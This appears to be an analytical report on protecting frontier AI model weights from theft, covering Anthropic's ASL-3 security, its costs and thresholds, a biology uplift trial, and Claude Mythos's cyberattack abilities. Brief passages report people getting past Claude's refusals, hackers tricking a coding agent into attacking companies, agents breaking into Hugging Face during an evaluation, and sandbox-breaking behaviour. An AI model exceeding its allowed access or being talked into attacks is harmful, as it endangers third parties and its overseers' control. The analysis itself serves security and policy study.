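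A limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch a theft that would have taken one night to more than a week, giving the developer longer to notice it. This helps only if someone is monitoring the traffic, because a patient intruder could send the file even more slowly. A large developer also can't apply a 10-megabit limit to all its outgoing traffic, because it has to send out the model's answers. A service that produced a million words a second would send roughly 48 megabits of text per second, assuming six bytes a word. The developer would need separate limits for different machines, and a thief might still try to disguise pieces of the file as answers. Someone who carries out a disk avoids the network altogether, which is one reason the limits need two-party control and physical security alongside them.

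Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025. It expected to tighten them until copying the weights undetected became very difficult, even for an intruder who had already got past most of its other defences. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

### Cost and lead time

Strong security takes money and effort, so developers need thresholds to decide which models get it. Anthropic says its thresholds are meant to keep protections proportionate, with the strictest on the most dangerous models and more freedom everywhere else.

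Anthropic has not published the dollar cost of ASL-3, but it expected the security standard to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees. In May 2025, it had 5.2 per cent in security and related roles. At that share, a hypothetical company of 1,000 people would have 52 in such roles. At an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $26 million a year, about a third of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. This excludes equipment and the time other employees lose to approvals and reviews. A frontier company can afford this, but a start-up with 20 employees would have only one person in security, who could not run a hundred controls.

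Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post about the policy's rewrite, says that the company put ASL-3 in place alone and with a reasonable burden on its operations. Anthropic has an interest in saying so. However, Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much effort the protections took. Both statements can be true, and Anthropic did keep growing while it operated under ASL-3. This is fairly good evidence that a leading company can bear the burden of security aimed at criminals and terrorists, but not much evidence about the burden of keeping out states.

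Some security work takes time no matter how much a developer spends. Anthropic published its list of planned ASL-3 security controls seven months before it activated them, and by then many were already in place. RAND warned in 2024 that avoiding serious gaps is very hard and requires a broad set of measures, so a developer can't get most of the benefit by adopting only a few.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is the most concrete plan so far for the level of security that should stop organised criminals. It consists of 262 controls against 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a catalogue that many security teams already know, published by NIST, the American standards agency. It designed the plan so that a developer could carry it out in stages over 6 to 12 months.

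That period is an estimate, and a company that starts with poor security may well take longer. The number of controls can't be compared directly with Anthropic's hundred or so, because Anthropic was counting additions to an existing programme and organisations may split the same measures into different numbers of controls. But the plan gives a rough idea of the delay. A developer that started work only after a worrying test result would leave a dangerous model poorly protected for six months or more, and by then the developer might well have trained a more capable one.

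Under the 2025 policy, if ASL-3 security wasn't ready when a model needed it, Anthropic could store the weights in a small isolated network that met the standard. If it couldn't do that, it would delete them. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Training did not have to wait for the deployment standard to be ready.

### Thresholds that nobody can measure precisely

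By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models had come out by the time researchers finished them. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

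Under Anthropic's rule, any model that the company can't clear gets the stronger protection, so uncertain cases still have a definite answer. Once every new frontier model scores too high on the quick tests to be cleared, they all need ASL-3, and the threshold no longer separates one model from another. That may be the right outcome, but it gives up some of the proportionality that justified thresholds. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others. A company can tighten its own security because a model might be dangerous, but rival companies and governments are likely to want better evidence before they do the same.

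A second difficulty is that the company that pays for the protections also decides whether it needs them. In their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as one of Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting the policy. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

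Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 before it knew they were necessary. This counts in its favour, but it is a weak test of the incentive to avoid stricter security, because ASL-3 turned out to be manageable and Anthropic had already done most of the work. The temptation would be much greater if the next level meant years of effort or losing the lead to a competitor. Anthropic also narrowed the insider rule, which shows that a company can reduce the burden by leaving the threshold alone and changing the protections it triggers. Anthropic announced that change and gave reasons, so there is no need to assume bad faith, but a rule is a weak constraint if the company that wrote it can amend it a week before it applies.

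Outside review would help. The 2026 policy introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger of its models every three to six months. Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a report covers models that could automate AI research and its public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to ask for a review. Williams and Freund still think Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework".

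### Whether security begins too late

Even a developer that measures a model's capabilities honestly may secure its weights too late. Anthropic's policy allowed about a month for the full assessment, and a thief could take the finished weights in that time.

Anthropic reduced this problem for Opus 4 by starting its preparations before the model was ready, without waiting for a firm result. A fixed threshold works best as a deadline. The developer estimates when a model might cross it and starts the work, which takes 6 to 12 months, that far ahead. Forecasting what models will be able to do a year ahead is difficult, so the developer has to start even earlier to be safe.

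Anthropic went further towards putting security first when it announced a training delay in late 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company moved the start from November to January because it had raised the standards it wanted to meet first. It built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal, and moved more than 100 additional employees to work on safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he might extend it if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

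A six-week delay is significant when only a few months separate the leading American companies. The delay also served other purposes, including work on the model's values, so it can't all be attributed to weight security. But it addresses the objection about timing better than the 2025 policy did, because the defences are in place before the weights exist.

### Doubts that Anthropic met its own standard

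Some critics have doubted that Anthropic achieved ASL-3 security, mainly because Claude runs on cloud companies' machines. Executives and data-centre managers at these companies, some of which compete with Anthropic, might be able to reach the weights. If the policy treats these people as "sophisticated insiders", it leaves them out of scope, though few readers would have thought of them as insiders.

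Defenders of Anthropic's position reply that the standard still covers theft by people at a partner company who can touch the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights. Anthropic says that partners must have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, records of access and approval before anyone deploys a model. The disagreement then depends on how many people outside Anthropic have authorised access, which isn't public. A few dozen would be much less worrying than several hundred. Defenders are also right that leaving attackers out of scope doesn't mean Anthropic would tolerate theft by them, but the standard is a claim about which attackers the company can stop.

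Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that its first version of ASL-3 would "almost certainly not be perfect", and listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls among the work still to do. The standard required Anthropic to have plans for audits, but not to pass one. Outside auditors had examined an early design, and their suggestions led to improvements, but nobody has published an independent finding that the finished system could withstand the attackers on the list.

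According to Mathur, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by November 2026. Amodei said AI tools were finding flaws on this scale across the industry. The total is hard to interpret because many of the issues may have been trivial or unrelated to the weights. But some probably existed when Anthropic judged that it met ASL-3, which is a reason to treat any such judgement as provisional.

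None of this shows that Anthropic failed, and no theft of its weights is publicly known. Opus 4 appears to have been better protected than its predecessors, though outsiders can't verify by how much.

### The policy after Opus 4

In October 2024 Anthropic revised the policy to clarify which attackers ASL-3 security should stop, and in March 2025 it added the threshold for help to state weapons programmes. It rewrote the whole document in February 2026, dropping radiological and nuclear weapons and dividing chemical and biological weapons into two thresholds. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps both thresholds.

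| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve ASL-3 | A strong argument that misuse or theft won't make individuals and small teams much more dangerous, with precautions against opportunistic theft |
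| Novel weapons | Replace the rare expert whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse, and advise policymakers | The same kind of argument for better-resourced attackers too, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |

The first threshold is much the same as the one that mattered for Opus 4. The second concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. Such a team can afford better hackers than a lone graduate, so the reasoning behind the 2025 list now leads to a list of more capable attackers.

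Anthropic recommends SL4, which is meant to stop routine state operations, for the second threshold but does not promise to reach it alone. It says that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped to build better defences while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

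Critics saw this as a retreat. The old policy had implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable, and the blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes a later exchange in which Nathan Calvin, another critic, included the loss of these commitments in a list of complaints about the company. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including very aggressive filtering of biological requests and the delay of its Mythos model.

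Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They note that a footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors didn't match them. The promise was therefore always conditional, although many people read it as firm and Anthropic had not corrected them. They also point out that the company did not weaken any existing protection. It changed the starting point for future ones. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if others were careless, and now starts from a lower one that it raises if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

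The argument from competition has some force when applied to weight theft. A thief who wants help with a new pathogen will go to whichever developer is easiest to rob. If three companies have equally capable models and two have poor security, SL4 at the third will protect the public very little. The argument fails when only one company's model has the dangerous capability, because the thief then has no other company to steal it from.

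Under the policy, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no other developer will soon match its model, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. But this promise applies only to models that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Even if Anthropic were the only developer whose model helps a team design a new biological weapon, the policy would not commit it to anything beyond ASL-3 security. Anthropic could still choose to do more, and it says it would strongly consider a pause in cases the promise doesn't cover.

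## The 2025 laboratory trial: how much AI models help a novice in biology

When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4, it knew that the model did well on biology tasks, but not whether a beginner could turn its answers into working experiments. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this over the following summer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They call it the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind in a physical laboratory.

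The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Both groups were taught about safety and had four hours of instruction on using AI models, but received no other teaching.

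The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials to ask for. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers chose as their main measure the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

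### Results

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, one more person succeeded in the group without AI than in the group with it. The models seem to have helped with growing cells, though the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among those who attended nearly every session. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

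So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence for or against the models helping. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Given the rates they saw, they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### What the 1.4 estimate rules out

The researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible effects and the probability of each. They estimated that a person with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies in that range.

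The interval makes a very large effect unlikely, with only about a 2.5 per cent chance that the models multiplied success by more than 2.62. It does not rule out that they doubled success, cut it by a quarter or made no difference. The researchers put the probability that the models helped at all at about 85 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

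The estimate of 1.42 applies to a single task. The estimate for completing all three core tasks was slightly lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, although a gain on each task might be expected to multiply over the whole sequence. At the trial's rate, about 66 of 1,000 similar novices would finish the core tasks with the internet alone. With models, the central estimate is about 87, with an interval from 46 to 155.

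All these figures apply to beginners working with mid-2025 models over 156 hours of laboratory time. The interval accounts for the chance variation in testing a small group, but not for better models or more persistent users.

### How closely the trial resembles a theft

The models ran without safety filters, much as they would for someone who had stolen the weights. Any refusals trained into the models probably made little difference, because the tasks looked like ordinary laboratory work.

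In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had a working laboratory and supplies, which a terrorist group would have to find. They also did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. But a serious group would have more than 156 hours (about four weeks of full-time work) and could recruit people with more talent or training. These differences affect how many people would succeed with or without AI, and it is hard to say whether they raise or lower the ratio between the two.

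The age of the models matters more. The trial included Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic put under ASL-3, so it is a fair guide to what a novice would have gained from a stolen copy of that model. It found no clear sign of the significant help that Anthropic had been unable to rule out, but it was too small to show that Anthropic was wrong. It is a much poorer guide to a theft in late 2026, when a thief would take a model more than a year newer.

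There is some evidence that newer models would have done better. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which begins with a planning step that needs only a computer. The notebooks show that only 29 people in the model group used a correct plan in their last attempt, although the original analysis counted 56 as having passed the planning step. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The lower figure had made clumsy laboratory work look like the main problem.

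Much of the failure, then, came from bad plans, and the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If all 60 people in the model group who started the task had used a correct plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Nobody seems to have published results from a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The nearest thing comes from the AI developer Reflection, which says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

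### Tests on paper and on computers

AI models have beaten experts on written biology questions since early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Participants in the trial could use o3, but it did not make them experts. Unlike an expert, a novice often doesn't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

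Early studies of planning also found little effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. It also describes a RAND exercise in which attack plans written with AI were not significantly more workable than plans written without it. Both studies tested models much weaker than those of 2026.

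The results are very different when the whole task can be done at a computer. The same review cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks related to biosecurity. This ratio is well above the top of the trial's interval. The gap suggests that models help far more with analysis than with physical work, though the studies used different people and measures.

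Reflection ran a small planning trial before releasing its Beam model. The trial compared novices using Beam with novices using the open-weight Kimi K3, so it measured marginal risk, meaning the risk Beam would add beyond that of a model already available. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. Such a trial can inform a developer, but it can't show how much a stolen model would help someone in a laboratory.

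### Help for people who already have expertise

Novices may be the wrong people to worry about, because although they are by far the largest group, they are also the least able to steal a frontier model or use one well. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. The article also reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which trained scientists had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some found ways round the restrictions after Claude refused. The scientists may not have meant any harm, since legitimate laboratories do similar work.

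The most detailed evidence on experts comes from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5. The company tested a version without safeguards. In one exercise, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of AI models, planned a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap.

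In a second, defensive exercise, six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist outscored every pair that had one. The graders thought such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

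If these results hold up, the model made up for missing expertise and saved a lot of time. But the samples are tiny, and neither exercise appears to have had a comparison group working without the model. Self-reports are also unreliable. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less impressed. In a chemistry exercise, seven chemists used the model and a comparison group of three used only the internet. Anthropic says the model gave significant uplift, but three people are too few to say how much.

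Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as having crossed its threshold for known weapons. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, because it was still weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from serious errors, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Even so, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the card's summary that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

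Anthropic reached the same two conclusions in July about Claude Opus 5, a less capable model than Mythos 5. It later found that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that this finding relied heavily on labour-intensive evaluations by people. Such evaluations are probably more informative than quizzes, but they are slow, expensive and hard for others to repeat.

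Anthropic had expected states to gain little from Opus 4. In the June card, it said that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think states were making this a priority, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. But planning only for criminals makes less sense as models get better at helping experts, because the groups with the most to gain are increasingly those with the best hackers.

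### The bottleneck objection

Sceptics reply that information was never the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, because someone still has to do the laboratory work and obtain the equipment and materials. Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher at Southern Cross University in Australia, says that having the recipe is not the same as being able to carry it out. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, which relays his remarks from Australia's ABC, says the equipment and materials cost tens of thousands of dollars. Governments can also make materials harder to get. In late 2026 the United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. On this view, stolen weights would add little, and the money spent guarding them would do more good elsewhere.

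*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that sceptics lump together skills of very different difficulty. "Tacit knowledge" is know-how that people learn by practice and struggle to write down. Some of it, such as handling small volumes of liquid, takes days to learn with supervision or weeks without. Expert judgement, such as working out why an experiment has failed in an undocumented way, can take years. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to causing harm needs only the skills that take days or weeks to learn.

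The trial's results partly support both sides. Of the participants without AI, more than half learned to grow human cells, which many had thought a beginner would find hard, but about 93 per cent failed to complete the core tasks. The basic skills were therefore not enough in the time they had.

Robots may also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, includes a real experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot that successfully assembled DNA. Someone using such a robot needs less dexterity, but they still need the robot and the materials to put in it, and assembling DNA is only one step in a long process.

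The bottleneck objection is more convincing for a lone novice than for a well-funded team, which already has a laboratory and people who know how to use it. Its supporters also sometimes overstate it. Suppose an attack requires both obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. If a model makes success in the laboratory 1.4 times as likely, it makes the whole attack 1.4 times as likely to succeed, however hard the materials are to get. The absolute increase is small when the materials are hard to get, and whether it matters depends on how bad the attack would be.

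### Same trial, different conclusions

People can therefore agree on everything the trial found and still disagree about whether to pay for security. In the illustrative example below, every number except the trial's 1.42 is invented. The example assumes that uplift in the laboratory carries over in full to the chance of an attack, and that better security makes a stolen copy 10 percentage points less likely to reach would-be attackers.

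| | Sceptic | Supporter of precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by novices without the model | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths in such an attack | 1 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year without the model | 1 | 1,000 |
| Extra expected deaths a year if they have it (uplift of 1.42) | 0.42 | 420 |
| Expected deaths a year that security prevents | 0.042 | 42 |
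| Value at $10 million a life | $420,000 | $420 million |

Suppose the security costs $26 million a year, the earlier estimate for security staff at a hypothetical company of 1,000 people. The sceptic would refuse to pay that, while the supporter of precaution would think the security worth much more.

Better data on uplift would not settle the disagreement between the sceptic and the supporter, because they disagree about the baseline probability of such an attack and how many people it would kill, and a laboratory trial can't measure either. Even at an uplift of 2.62, the top of the trial's interval, security is worth about $1.6 million to the sceptic and $1.6 billion to the supporter. The sceptic would pay for security only if the uplift were about 27, while the supporter would pay at 1.03.

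Uplift in the laboratory probably doesn't raise the likelihood of an outbreak by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If smaller effects scale in proportion, an uplift of 1.42 would raise the likelihood by about 10 per cent. Both values in the example would then fall by three quarters, to about $105,000 and $105 million, and neither person would change their mind.

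A sceptic can fairly object that this reasoning justifies almost any expense if the assumed number of deaths is large enough. Supporters of precaution need some evidence for the baseline risk, and at present they have mostly expert judgement. The same reasoning might even seem to justify restricting YouTube, which the participants found more useful than any model. But restricting YouTube would take something away from millions of honest people. Protecting a model's weights from theft costs the developer money and slows its work somewhat, but customers can go on using the model as before. The case for precaution is therefore easier to make for weight security than for filters on the service, which also turn away honest biologists.

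## Claude Mythos in 2026: what a stolen model would mean for cyberattacks

In biology, the value of securing weights depends on how likely an attack is, and nobody has good data on that. Cyberattacks happen every day, so estimating their likelihood takes much less guesswork. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model, with up to $100 million of free use, to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

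Anthropic said it was hurrying because of proliferation. It expected other developers to reach the same abilities before long, and some might not be careful about who could use those abilities.

### What Mythos can do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Mythos Preview found a vulnerability that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model wrote an exploit that combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

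According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

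Anthropic has an interest in reporting large numbers, but security researchers, nearly all from outside firms, have checked some of its findings. Of the 1,752 vulnerabilities they examined that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in open-source software, about 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. The raw totals therefore exaggerate how severe the flaws are, though most of the flaws exist.

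Finding flaws is only part of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos could carry out a whole attack in a 32-step simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed the institute's simulations from start to finish. A newer version of Mythos later succeeded in 6 of 10, but the improvement may be luck, since in a test this small two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Even the lower rate would be useful to a criminal. Someone with a 30 per cent chance of getting into each of five similar networks would have an 83 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Real networks are probably harder to attack, because their staff may notice an intruder and respond.

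AI agents have also attacked real companies. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. In August, hackers used Cursor, a coding agent, to attack seven companies by convincing it that the attack wasn't real (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026). These hackers didn't need to steal any weights, which shows that filters on a service can fail too.

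### Why restricted access depends on the weights

Keeping a model off the market stops people from using it through the developer's service, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights. A company that withheld a dangerous model but guarded its weights poorly would lose the revenue and deny honest users the benefits, while the people it was most worried about could still steal the model. If a state stole the weights and kept them secret, withholding the model would still have some value because criminals wouldn't have it, but that value would be gone if the thief published the weights.

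This became more important in June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted defenders and Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. The November versions, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, work the same way. When a Fable customer asks for help with tasks such as writing an exploit, separate classifiers block the request and an older model answers, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The public is therefore using the restricted model's weights through filters, and a thief who copied the weights behind Fable would have Mythos. This means Anthropic can't protect Mythos by keeping it on a few machines.

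Anthropic's other models have also been catching up with Mythos. In June, Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, while the public model Opus 4.8 scored 40 per cent, The Decoder reports. In November, Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent. The two were roughly equal on Anthropic's other cyber tests, according to Mediasat. The June and November scores come from different tests, and some of the published flaws may have been in the models' training data. Still, it would now make little sense to guard the weights of Mythos much more closely than those of Opus.

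A small group seems to have got past Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview without taking the weights. In April, Bloomberg reported that the group, whose members talked on the chat service Discord, had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the report, the group used details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for attacks.

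Anthropic does not appear to have publicly confirmed the breach. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. According to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed by the end of April how the group got in or whether it had cut off their access. The website devtake claims that Anthropic confirmed the breach on 29 April, but the headlines it cites mention only an investigation. The report is probably true, because the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

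If so, the group had a login, which Anthropic could cancel, whereas it would have had no control over a copy of the weights. The incident shows how quickly people tried to get access to the model and that a contractor was enough to provide it, but it isn't evidence that the weights were poorly protected.

### Criminals can use what they steal

A criminal gang that steals a model like Mythos can start using it the same week against the kinds of target the gang already attacks. Theft therefore puts the capability for cyberattacks in malicious hands almost automatically. Theft is less certain to put a bioweapons capability in malicious hands, because most hackers have no use for a pathogen and the model usually has to pass from them to people who want to make a weapon and have a laboratory.

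The gang would need hardware to run Mythos, which has about 8 trillion weights according to industry estimates reported by the Financial Times. Holding that many in memory would take between 56 and 200 of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres, depending on how much the thief compressed the file. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, running one copy for a weekend would cost about $8,000 to $29,000, which is too much for most amateurs but not for a gang that collects large ransoms.

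Skilled hackers are scarce, so a stolen model would let even an expert gang attack many more targets at once. A gang able to steal the model from Anthropic is already very good at hacking, so the model would add less to its skill than to a beginner's. The thief may also be an employee with no hacking ability who sells the weights to skilled hackers.

One theft could also make the next one easier. Anthropic's 2025 list of attackers to defend against left out about ten non-state groups because they could find and exploit unknown software flaws. A stolen Mythos would give much of that ability to gangs that lack it, and AI companies would be among their targets. Defences designed for what criminals could do in 2025 would no longer stop the same criminals. A company can use its own models to look for flaws in its systems first, as Anthropic does, but this only works while those models are better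 than the attackers'.

Cyberattacks are a reason to secure model weights even for someone who dismisses the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons, and their harm is easier to estimate. Anthropic says the global cost of cybercrime is hard to estimate but might be $500 billion a year. If a stolen model raised that cost by 1 per cent, or $5 billion, then security that made the theft 10 percentage points less likely would save the public an expected $500 million a year. Security staff at a company of 1,000 people are assumed to cost $26 million. At that cost, the security would pay for itself if the stolen model raised the cost of cybercrime by only about a twentieth of 1 per cent.

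The calculation assumes that criminals couldn't get a similar model elsewhere. In 2026, open-weight models were still worse than Mythos at building exploits, but in a test by the security company AISLE, eight of them recognised one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

### The defenders' head start

The skills needed to break into software are also the skills needed to repair it, and a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. In biology, a model that helps someone make a virus may also help someone else design a vaccine, but the vaccine still has to go through trials and be given to people.

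Once users install that fix, the flaw is no use to anyone who steals the model later. Anthropic's testing suggests how much such fixes can matter. In one experiment, Mythos Preview attacked a simplified version of Firefox with some of its protections removed, and ran code of its choosing in 72.4 per cent of attempts. Nearly every success depended on the same two flaws, and without them the rate fell below 5 per cent.

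Delaying a theft has value even if the model is eventually stolen. As an invented example, if Mythos Preview could find 1,000 usable flaws in important software on the day Anthropic finished it, and defenders closed a tenth of those remaining each month, a thief who took the model after six months would find about 530 of them, and one who took it after a year about 280. The danger would fall somewhat more slowly than the number of flaws, because an attacker needs only one to get into a given target. But it would still fall, whereas a model that can help with a known pathogen can go on doing so for years.

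The head start is temporary. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Keeping Mythos secure for a year might therefore achieve most of what security can for that model. Anthropic then has to protect the next one, because the newest model can still find bugs that older, now less dangerous models missed. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each generation of Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 found them at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1.

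How much defenders gain also depends on how quickly they fix things, and so far they have been slow.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 530 high or critical vulnerabilities | 75 (14%) |
| 7 June | 1,596 vulnerabilities of all kinds | 97 (6%) |

The first row comes from Anthropic and the second from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The rows cover different sets of flaws, so they don't show the rate falling. Anthropic points out that the May count came early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and that the count probably missed some fixes. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Little had improved by September, when the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that maintainers had fixed less than 1 per cent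 of everything Mythos had found.

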